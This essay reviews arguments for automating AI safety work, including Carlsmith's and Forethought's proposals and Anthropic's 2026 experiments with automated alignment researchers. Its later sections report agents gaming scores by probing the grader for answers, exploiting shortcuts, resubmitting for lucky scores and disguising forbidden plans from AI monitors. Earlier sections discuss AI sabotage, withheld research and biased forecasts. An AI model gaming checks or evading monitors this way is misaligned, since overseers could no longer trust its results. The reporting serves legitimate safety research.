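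The third premise has changed most since 2025. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had complained that people in AI safety dismissed slowing down as infeasible without much thought. In his 2026 essay, Carlsmith largely agrees. He thinks a large coalition of countries could monitor computing power well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

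His main reason is that computing power is easier to monitor than ideas. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would need between three and four halvings to catch up, which would take a little over two years. A project with 1% would need about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow the search for better algorithms, though automated research could speed it up.

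An international pause also needs a way to approve the next step once it is safe. A national regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets confidential. At an international body, staff from rival countries would have to read the same details, and Carlsmith expects governments to assume that the secrets would leak. He suggests AI-assisted verification might help. An AI inspector that could confirm a safety claim without revealing how the system worked would be an epistemic tool for governance, and it would do something human inspectors can't easily do.

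Deciding when to end a pause would be harder still, because the decision could depend on a change in risk of one percentage point or less, and nobody knows how to check a forecast that precise about an event that can happen only once. On Carlsmith's rough figures, and ignoring side effects such as concentrated power, another year of pausing is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure weighs the extra year against other threats to humanity's survival, and the higher one weighs it against people's ordinary risk of dying while they wait for medicine developed by superintelligent AI.

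So the third premise holds in a weaker form, that people might manage a few years of restraint. This helps Carlsmith's case, because a few years may be too short for human researchers but long enough for many fast AI ones. He had joined Anthropic, which builds frontier AI, before he published the 2026 essay. He says he speaks only for himself, but his conclusion that alignment work should continue alongside restraint suits his employer.

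Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They imply that safety work would probably fail without AI labour, but not that AI labour would make it succeed, or that trying to use it wouldn't make matters worse. The argument also needs the premise that AI can help safely before people have made some radical advance in alignment. Carlsmith thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who would give up such a powerful source of help in advance.

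### The view that human-led progress must come first

The best-known opponents of that further premise lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares explained that MIRI chose its research problems partly because people could not safely hand them to a machine without solving them first.

By 2024 the institute had lost confidence that people would solve them in time. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, Malo Bourgon wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, so MIRI would put more effort into an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A footnote reports Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would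 first make people more intelligent, perhaps by uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to those more intelligent people.

MIRI thus accepts Carlsmith's second premise but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Carlsmith quotes two of Yudkowsky's reasons. The first is that an AI that could solve alignment would have to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, which are the subjects it would need to master to escape control. The second is that its work would be very hard to check. Yudkowsky points out that people have argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, although both are honest and human. With an AI, they would have to judge the work of something alien that might be lying. The chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds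 It, Everyone Dies* discusses the idea of directing AI to solve the alignment problem.

Carlsmith's reply depends on a more modest target than superintelligence. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 that people aim for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith takes this to mean AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so the minimum product can't be harder to build. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the minimum product and then use it to help with the remaining work.

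This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human researchers could solve the whole problem, but a weaker one to MIRI, whose leaders think even the minimum product may be beyond researchers no smarter than today's. Carlsmith accepts that they may be right. In that case people would have to give up superintelligence or enhance human researchers, though automated research could still help by producing evidence of the danger.

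MIRI's alternative also has a serious problem, which is that it would take a long time. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to need more than a decade of restraint, because people would have to develop it, apply it and then wait for the enhanced researchers to work at the speed of biological brains. Uploaded minds could work faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the technology. A plan that needs decades of restraint is especially vulnerable to secret projects whose algorithms keep improving.

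The objection is weaker against many epistemic tools than against automated alignment research. A system that checks whether a data centre is obeying a limit on computing power doesn't need to know how to align a superintelligence. MIRI's own plan needs a treaty, and the treaty will need some way to detect cheating, so such tools could complement that plan even if AI never contributes a useful idea about alignment. But an AI system that advises presidents or negotiates between them would have to understand psychology and game theory, two of the subjects on Yudkowsky's list.

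### Checking the work

How well AI can help depends largely on whether people can recognise good work. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results. In some fields they check whether a number goes up, as Anthropic later did in its experiments with automated alignment researchers. In ordinary science they rely on experiments and mathematics, and he thinks they have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and the study of the far future, they can only think and argue. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental part first, and then use a great deal of automated experimental research to find better ways of checking the conceptual part.

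Carlsmith says he is generally less worried about checking forecasting than about checking alignment research. That is reasonable for a question such as whether the next model will pass a certain test, which will be answered within months. It is much less reasonable for whether a superintelligence would seize power if it could, because the answer would come too late to be useful. He concedes in a footnote that risk evaluation may be an exception to his optimism, because it overlaps so much with alignment research. The tools he most clearly counts as safety work therefore include some of the hardest to check.

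An AI's good record on questions that resolve quickly is evidence about slower ones only if the skill carries over. To study whether it does, Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that researchers can still check, and using the result to judge how far to trust it on problems they can't check. Researchers could also build simulated societies, ask an AI to predict what will happen in them, and run them forward to test the predictions. The simulations would always give a clear answer, but a real society on the verge of superintelligence might differ from them in the ways that matter.

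Deliberate sabotage would make an AI system's work harder to check. Carlsmith compares reviewing an employee's work for honest mistakes with reviewing it for sabotage by someone who wants the company to fail. An AI system that wanted power might also withhold its best research, which no check on the finished work would reveal. An AI forecaster could be accurate about elections and epidemics for years and bias only its estimates of the danger from AI, and its record would make people less likely to suspect it. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do top-level research may well have no such plans, particularly if they come soon and resemble the models of 2025, but he wants tests that don't depend on this.

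### Time and political will

Carlsmith worries more about practical problems than theoretical ones. AI might learn to do capabilities research well before it can help much with safety. The period in which AI is useful for safety work might be short, or companies might devote too little computing power and staff to using it. Safety groups could also start too early, before better models make the work easy. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how much present effort should go into automating safety work rather than doing it directly, so a funder can't use his argument to decide whether the next million dollars should go to a risk forecaster or an alignment team.

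Carlsmith also worries that people who delegate too much will understand the world less well, even if the AI does what they intended. But he thinks the direct benefits would probably be worth it in that case. On complacency, he insists that human work still matters a great deal, especially before automation.

Lack of political will is the largest obstacle for the tools Carlsmith lists under restraint. In *Paths and waystations* he says that governments could in principle pause AI development already, and that if they mainly lack the will, it isn't clear how much AI labour would help. In the 2026 essay he adds that restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, so large amounts of AI labour may help less with restraint than with technical research. He expects attitudes to change as the effects of AI become harder to deny.

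There are some signs of this. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a reporter's account of a visit to Congress by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called an employee petition for pacing AI development "very important" and was open to mandatory testing before release, but said the "right version matters a lot". Better forecasts might persuade more executives to talk this way. To give up a lead over a rival, they would also need some assurance that the rival will stop.

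## Forethought's case for moving people into building AI tools

Carlsmith argued that safety work must use AI labour, but he didn't say how many people should spend their time preparing for it. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published the same month, March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought recommend that about 30% of the people who work on existential risk focus on useful AI tools now. They think more than half could reasonably do so by the time such tools are "a big deal". Most of these people would have to come from other safety work, so here the tools openly compete with that work for people.

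### Three clusters of tools

Forethought sorts the tools by which step of dealing with a danger they help with. Epistemic tools, such as forecasters and fact checkers, help people see a challenge coming and work out how they could respond. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) later described some of these tools in more detail. One is "community notes for everything", which would attach context to misleading content anywhere on the internet if many readers found the context helpful.

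Coordination tools help groups agree on a response. In a podcast about the essay, Vaintrob said that human negotiators can revise a proposal only a few times, because each round takes so much research and discussion. If each party had an AI delegate that knew its preferences, the delegates could try a huge number of versions and bring the best one back for people to approve. The AI inspector that Carlsmith suggested is also a coordination tool.

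Risk-targeted tools each address one danger. For example, a screening system could stop people from ordering the DNA for a new pandemic virus. Forethought also puts automated alignment research in this category. It hopes automation could turn alignment from a problem that nobody can solve in time into one that only needs enough computing power.

The 30% therefore covers much more than epistemic tools. An alignment researcher who leaves to build a fact checker counts towards it, but so does one who spends a year training an AI system to run alignment experiments and has hardly left the field. Vaintrob called the risk-targeted cluster "sort of a cop-out", since it includes automating whatever people already work on. Forethought doesn't divide the 30% between the clusters, so a funder can't use it to work out how many people should leave alignment research.

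Coordination tools have the clearest potential for harm. A government that could commit itself to automatic retaliation would be better at deterring attacks, but also better at extortion. Forethought also worries that a small group could use such tools to hold on to power, or that humanity could bind itself to a bad choice before it was wise enough to choose well.

### Four ways to bring a tool forward

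Someone who wants a tool sooner can start with data and tests. A collection of bad decisions makes it easier to train a model to avoid them, and a good benchmark gives developers a target. Forecasting needs records of events with reliable dates, because developers can't test whether a model would have predicted an event if its training data included the outcome. Vaintrob suggests using obscure events, such as developments in a tiny city that nobody tracks elsewhere.

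Another way is to improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it, for example, search for evidence and check its own draft before answering. Vaintrob recalls a 2023 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that scaffolding, better prompts and extra training on a task could improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in its original training. The next model may make this work unnecessary, but a good dataset should last longer because developers can use it to train that model too.

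People can also persuade company leaders and governments to spend computing power on these tools, or make a tool easier to adopt. For example, a civil servant who isn't allowed to paste confidential documents into a commercial chatbot might use one that runs on the ministry's own computers. Forethought leaves out work on learning algorithms because a better algorithm would usually speed up dangerous applications along with useful ones.

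### Why a few months could matter

Forethought expects to bring most tools forward by months rather than decades, so its case depends on those months being valuable. They would be especially valuable if they changed whether a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one.

Suppose that in month 12 AI becomes able to help an amateur design a pandemic virus. A screening tool for DNA orders would be ready in month 15 without special effort, and the companies that make DNA would need three more months to install it.

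| | Danger arrives | Tool ready | Tool in use | Months without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | 12 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| Tool ready four months sooner | 12 | 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Same, but companies can install it in one month | 12 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| Tool four months sooner, danger one month sooner | 11 | 11 | 14 | 3 |

If the chance of an attack is 1% in each unprotected month, having the tool four months sooner cuts the total chance from 5.9% to 2%. But the tool has to be finished early enough for companies to install it before the danger arrives. Forethought similarly says in a footnote that a capability has to come early enough for people to build other systems on it.

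These dates suit the argument, but nobody knows when either capability will arrive. If the tool is equally likely to come into use at any point from a year before the danger to a year after it, a three-month speed-up changes the order only one time in eight. The speed-up also shortens the dangerous period if the tool still comes late, and does nothing if the tool would have been early anyway. A one-in-eight chance of protecting the world from a pandemic is well worth some people's time, but how many depends on what else they could do.

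### What 30% means in people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as governance. Thirty percent of that is 330 people. Vaintrob called the 30% "a loose number" and thought it would mean roughly five times as many people as were then working on such tools. That implies that about 66 people were already working on them and about 264 more would have to move. The true figures are probably larger, because the count misses many academics and the existential risk field also includes people who work on pandemics and nuclear war.

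If 264 people moved, the number doing direct work would fall from 1,034 to 770, and those remaining would need to become 34% more productive to keep output the same. This calculation understates the value of a tool like DNA screening, which protects people without making any safety researcher more productive. It overstates the value of a tool that takes two years to build, because the people who move stop their direct work immediately.

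The numbers also make the disagreement with Qureshi look smaller. Qureshi's "few hundred" covers only epistemic and coordination tools, while Forethought's 30%, or 330 people, also covers risk-targeted tools. If half of those 330 worked on risk-targeted tools, 165 would be left for epistemic and coordination tools, which may be fewer than Qureshi wants. They disagree more about where the people should come from, since only Forethought asks people in existing safety jobs to switch.

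Some recruitment has already begun. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend 12 weeks of 2025 on pilot projects in epistemics and coordination. The foundation also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the Forethought essay. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* goes further than either Forethought or Qureshi, suggesting that better collective reasoning and coordination might deserve higher priority than technical alignment. But someone who heard about the internet in 1980 might have predicted far better collective decisions than it has brought, which is a reason not to expect too much from AI tools.

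### The comparison with technical work

Forethought gives two reasons to think building tools will often do more good than direct technical work. AI will do a growing share of all research, so people who help direct it can influence far more work than they could do themselves. The area is also underexplored relative to its importance.

Building AI tools could have very high leverage. Suppose an alignment researcher spends a year assembling examples of good research, and these examples let AI systems do the work of 100 researchers three months sooner. The field gains 25 researcher-years for the one it gave up. It would break even if the examples brought the work forward by only four days.

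But this assumes that the AI systems do good work, that somebody pays for the computing power and that the examples are what was missing. If researchers can't tell good results from bad, the 25 researcher-years may be worth very little. Experienced alignment researchers are best able to choose the examples and judge the results, so building this kind of tool takes away the people direct work needs most.

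The argument from neglect also weakens as more people move into the work. The first person to collect examples of good alignment research may add a great deal, but the hundredth will probably add much less. Neglect is therefore a good reason to move the first few dozen people, but a poor reason to choose 30% over 10%.

### The comparison with political work

Forethought prefers tools to political work for a different reason. Many people can build tools in parallel, whereas people who try to influence policy may end up "jostling for position around a small number of important levers". A senator has limited time for meetings about AI, so the tenth safety group to ask for one may displace the ninth. Forethought adds that tools may be more promising if AI advances faster than governments can respond.

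This argument is convincing about meetings with senators, but in much of AI governance, such as drafting technical standards or checking companies' safety reports, many people can work without getting in each other's way.

Two of Forethought's own four methods also depend on a small number of decision-makers. Only a few people decide how the largest AI companies use their computing power, and a tool for verifying treaties is useless until governments accept it. Vaintrob worried about adoption throughout the podcast. When asked what people might later wish they had started sooner, Vaintrob pointed to the time it takes to build interest in a tool and to change how institutions work. A government too slow to regulate AI may well be too slow to adopt an AI negotiator, so slow governments are a better argument for tools that don't need government adoption, such as automated alignment research.

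### Would companies build the tools anyway?

One commenter on the essay thought the share of people who should move into building AI tools was closer to 5% than 30%. The commenter argued that politicians, business leaders and academics want to know which policies will be popular and which research findings will hold up, so somebody will sell them AI forecasters and fact checkers, and that companies will pay for negotiation tools for mergers. The commenter concluded that safety funders should concentrate on automating safety, governance and strategy work, which has less commercial appeal. People in the field also have the notes, drafts and judgement needed to train AI systems for that work, and they can hire others to design the apps.

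One of the essay's authors replied that a tool which will eventually have a market may still arrive too late, and that epistemic and coordination tools may not be among the most profitable things to build. The author added that the same argument could apply to automating safety research, which may also happen by default because whichever company is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in it.

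That reply is only partly right. A company will pay for research that makes its models safe enough to sell, but it has much less reason to pay for research into whether it should stop building them. The objection is therefore strong against general-purpose tools but weak against specialised tools with no paying customer, such as one that forecasts how an AI treaty could fail.

Vaintrob was more optimistic about gaps in the market. In early 2025, 80% or 90% of the latest group of start-ups at the investor Y Combinator worked on AI, and Vaintrob saw their fast growth as a sign that there were more opportunities than people to take them. That was probably true, but the number of start-ups also suggests that the gaps with paying customers will close soon. Vaintrob compared some present work to digging a hole by hand when a big excavator is on its way, in which case it might be better to help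 build the next excavator.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore advise choosing work that AI will be slow to take over, such as collecting human judgments or running biological experiments. A short lead could also grow over time. For example, a better forecasting tool might produce useful data months earlier, and developers could train its successor on that data.

### Would the tools make AI itself advance faster?

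The worry that Elicit might bring dangerous AI closer also applies to these tools, even if nobody else were going to build them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that a negotiation tool could speed up AI by attracting investment, but could also slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small.

For a tool with larger side effects, they would weigh the benefit of having it sooner against what the world would have done with the extra time. In the last row of the timeline, for example, the screening tool brings the danger one month closer but still cuts the unprotected period from six months to three. However, everyone else preparing for AI loses that month, including people working on dangers that DNA screening doesn't address.

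Epistemic tools are a harder case than negotiation tools because research consists largely of judging evidence and choosing what to investigate. An AI system that gets better at this may also get better at building AI. In a discussion of *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, Wei Dai argued that AI systems lag in fields such as philosophy and long-term strategy because they need far more data than people do, and data in those fields is scarce. Teaching them to learn from less data would help there, but would also make them more powerful in general.

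The post's author agreed that this was one route and suggested two others: collecting more examples of good reasoning in these fields, or building scaffolding that gets better reasoning out of existing models. Both are on Forethought's list and seem less likely to speed up everything else. Neither is completely safe, because an AI system trained on many examples of good strategic reasoning could use that reasoning for its own ends.

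### When AI builds the tools

In *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026), Forethought asks what changes once AI systems do most of the work of building epistemic tools. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was that models weren't good enough. By 2026, many useful tools could probably run on existing models, and the larger obstacle was that few people had seriously tried to develop them. As AI does more of the development, Forethought expects computing power, users' trust and ways of knowing what is true to become the scarce resources.

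The argument for moving people changes if a company can turn computing power into a good fact checker within weeks, because a programmer who spends a year building one by hand will have achieved little. Forethought now recommends work that AI can't speed up so easily, such as recording researchers' discussions as they happen or collecting human judgments of which decisions were wise. It also wants people to persuade AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders to pay for the computing power. That work is useful, but the people doing it are again competing for the attention of a few powerful people. The 2026 essay gives no new figure to replace the 30%.

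Work on trust can't wait until the tools are better, because people are already choosing what to rely on. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models often replace traditional search and frequently give personal and highly specialised advice.

### Tools that mislead without anyone noticing

Forethought uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools that steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. It considers forecasting fairly safe from this, because people can soon check a forecast against events unless it is about the distant future.

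The most worrying case is conceptual research, which Carlsmith also considered the hardest kind to check. Suppose a developer trains an AI philosopher to explain what it would take for an AI system to be conscious, and rewards the explanations that readers find most illuminating. Like any model whose raters can't spot its mistakes, the AI may learn to be convincing instead of right, and more computing power would only make it more convincing. People might then hand the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Automated alignment research could contain similar hidden errors.

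Using another AI system to judge the explanations doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to know that the judge is right. In self-play, AI systems improve by practising against each other. Forethought suggests looking for forms of self-play that give people good reason to believe that winning requires being right. Debate between AI systems is one candidate, but experiments with human judges have given it only mixed support.

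The research needed to make an AI philosopher trustworthy is therefore largely the same as research on scalable oversight. Moving people from oversight into building AI philosophers would take them away from the problem that has to be solved first. This is the clearest case in which an epistemic tool both complements alignment research and competes with it for people.

Wei Dai doubts that partial measures are enough. In a discussion of the Forethought essay, Dai argued that people can be highly confident of avoiding catastrophic philosophical mistakes only if they understand the nature of philosophy. One of the essay's authors was aiming only for measures that would improve the odds but still leave the outcome partly to luck. Dai wanted the essay to state the remaining risk, in case the head of an AI company read it and decided that the problem was under control. The author replied that slower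 AI development would probably help too, but that even a very long pause wouldn't make the risk very low.

### Trust that becomes hard to move

Forethought calls the other main risk trust lock-in. People use tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use. A mediocre fact checker that arrives early could so keep its position after better ones appear, especially if it praises itself and criticises its rivals when users ask which to believe. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a worse scenario, in which AI helps people defend their false beliefs indefinitely.

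A forecaster is less likely to keep undeserved trust, because a rival with a better record can publish its own scores. But an extremely trusted forecaster could change the events it predicts. If everyone believed its forecast that a bank would fail, customers would withdraw their money, which might make the bank fail. Conceptual research has no scores to publish, so Forethought worries that people may adopt AI philosophers too easily, before anyone can tell whether they help.

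Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how such tools work. It also suggests that small organisations with good motives evaluate large companies' tools, which could cost less than building rival tools. That would be a sensible use of a few safety researchers, since a company is unlikely to pay for an honest comparison that it might lose.

Forethought also recommends getting some tools into use early, even before they are very good, which seems to invite the same problem. It answers that some tool will gain the advantage of being first anyway, and that people who worry about misplaced trust shouldn't leave that advantage to people who don't. This works if the careful developer's tool is more truthful. The developer can show this for an AI forecaster, but nobody yet knows how to show it for an AI philosopher.

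## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Forethought argued for automating alignment research on the assumption that AI systems could do the work well. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in two experiments in 2026. They gave AI agents an alignment problem, a way to measure progress and a few days to work, then compared the results with what people had achieved. Anthropic calls such agents automated alignment researchers (AARs), and they propose experiments, run them and analyse the results largely by themselves.

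### From assistant to researcher

AI help with research ranges from an assistant that fixes a bug on request to an agent that carries out a whole project. AI companies place their own work somewhere between the two. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use its GPT-5.6 Sol model at every stage of development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Anthropic reports that humans make only a single-digit percentage of its decisions about research direction.

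Outsiders can't easily check such claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

Controlled studies give the public firmer evidence, though on narrower tasks. In the newest, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it measured the improvement from one model to the next, not the benefit of using AI at all.

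That benefit has become hard to measure. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than their estimates, but can't tell by how much.

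Speed is also a poor guide to value, but most earlier studies measured little else. Of the 14 productivity studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine timed tasks and the rest counted code changes or lines of code. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

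An alignment team could likewise run three times as many experiments without learning three times as much. Anthropic's studies avoid part of this problem because they score the methods the research produced instead of the time it took.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, one of the problems on Finnveden's list. In this problem, a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for the more capable AI systems that people may have to supervise later.

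The teacher was a small model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The student had four billion. In the main task, they had to decide which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean that the teacher's mistakes had not lowered the student's score.

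Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy could train models, share findings with the others on a forum and send predictions to a server that returned a score.

The agents had several advantages. They worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work about 112. They also started with the code for the human-tuned methods and were free to invent new ones. A fairer comparison would have narrowed the gap but probably not closed it.

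Many of the winning ideas were easy to understand. One method, which scored 0.68, first trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect understanding and checking methods to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work for reasons people can't understand.

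### Shortcuts, and how well the methods travelled

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, where the student had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

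Other tricks targeted the scoring. An agent could change its answer to one test question, resubmit everything and see whether the score went up. If it did, the new answer was correct. Agents used this to extract the answers to the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but the agents could still submit as often as they liked and keep whichever version happened to score best. The figure of 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and tests on other data are better evidence.

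Those tests gave mixed results. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78. The failure is a reason for caution about methods discovered on tiny models, but it doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have worked on Sonnet 4.

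### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on work closer to what companies do before they release a model. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (cleverly worded requests that get a model to help with something harmful). For each behaviour, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

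The rules made the shortcuts from April harder. An agent had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and it never saw the test questions. Before training, it had to write a short paper describing its method, and AI monitors checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

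A method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that it covered. A geometric mean is zero if any of the results is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering only the easy benchmarks. A method that covered 40% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 27% but score zero.

On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and these methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Training against several benchmarks mattered, because a method the agents had developed on only one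 didn't carry over to others.

The improvements left much to fix. In side experiments on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% of the gap to perfect behaviour in one comparison and 29% in another.

A trial on a commercial model went better than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it had worked to raise the model's score on the same audit that produced these figures, and a company also has to worry about failures outside the ten. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

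Cheating continued on a smaller scale. The monitors caught it in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to hide it from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three for its failure, and none was the method the researchers finally reported.

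The true rate could be higher, since another copy of Opus 4.8 decided which suspicious runs counted as cheating. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents made little effort to avoid detection. An agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring system itself.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The 28 participants had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours.

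The researchers say this isn't a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. An agent whose first attempt damaged the model's mathematical ability could see the result and adjust the method, while a person whose idea had the same flaw scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so any score above zero was enough for an agent to beat the human ideas.

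The agents' score was also the best of about 150. Suppose that 150 methods all have a true score of 20, but random variation gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 3. The highest measured score will then be about 28. The best human idea came from a much smaller group, about four for each failure, and its score was an average over three training runs, which removes much of the luck.

The comparison is more convincing on cost. The model cost about $4 per agent-hour, while the people were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. A laboratory can get about 150 tested ideas for less than the price of one untested human idea, though it must also pay for roughly 75 hours of training on a single chip. Even if most of those ideas are mediocre, human researchers who are paid to think up training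 methods for a well-measured failure now compete with a much cheaper alternative.

### Whether human guidance helped

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on how much agents need human direction. In April, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as trying tools for examining a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. These agents improved faster and finished higher than agents without such hints, which soon settled on a few similar ideas but still ended at almost three times the human baseline.

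In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas that human researchers had written and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets of runs reached similar scores.

Separating the two kinds of guidance resolves most of the disagreement. The April hints pointed the agents in different directions but left them to work out their own ideas. The August ideas were specific proposals, which an agent could drop after a fair try. Wen and colleagues had already found that more detailed instructions could do harm. A fixed sequence of steps slowed the agents down, and so did a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work.

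In August, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help. This is harder to reconcile with the April results, because different ideas should have spread the agents out too. Perhaps variety mattered less because these failures already had well-known remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on a published approach. The August agents also began with a shared survey of earlier research and ran on a newer model, and either difference might explain the result. The two studies don't provide enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

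Both groups of August agents still relied on some human ideas, because they read that survey. When the researchers removed it in a test on sycophancy, the share of the distance covered fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single comparison. The agents seem to benefit from existing published work but gain little from one more researcher's idea. On the first of the three questions, this lowers the value of an extra person to suggest methods for problems like these.

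### Research without a ready-made score

The same model that did so well on benchmarks did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, chips for experiments and $3,000 of model use. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

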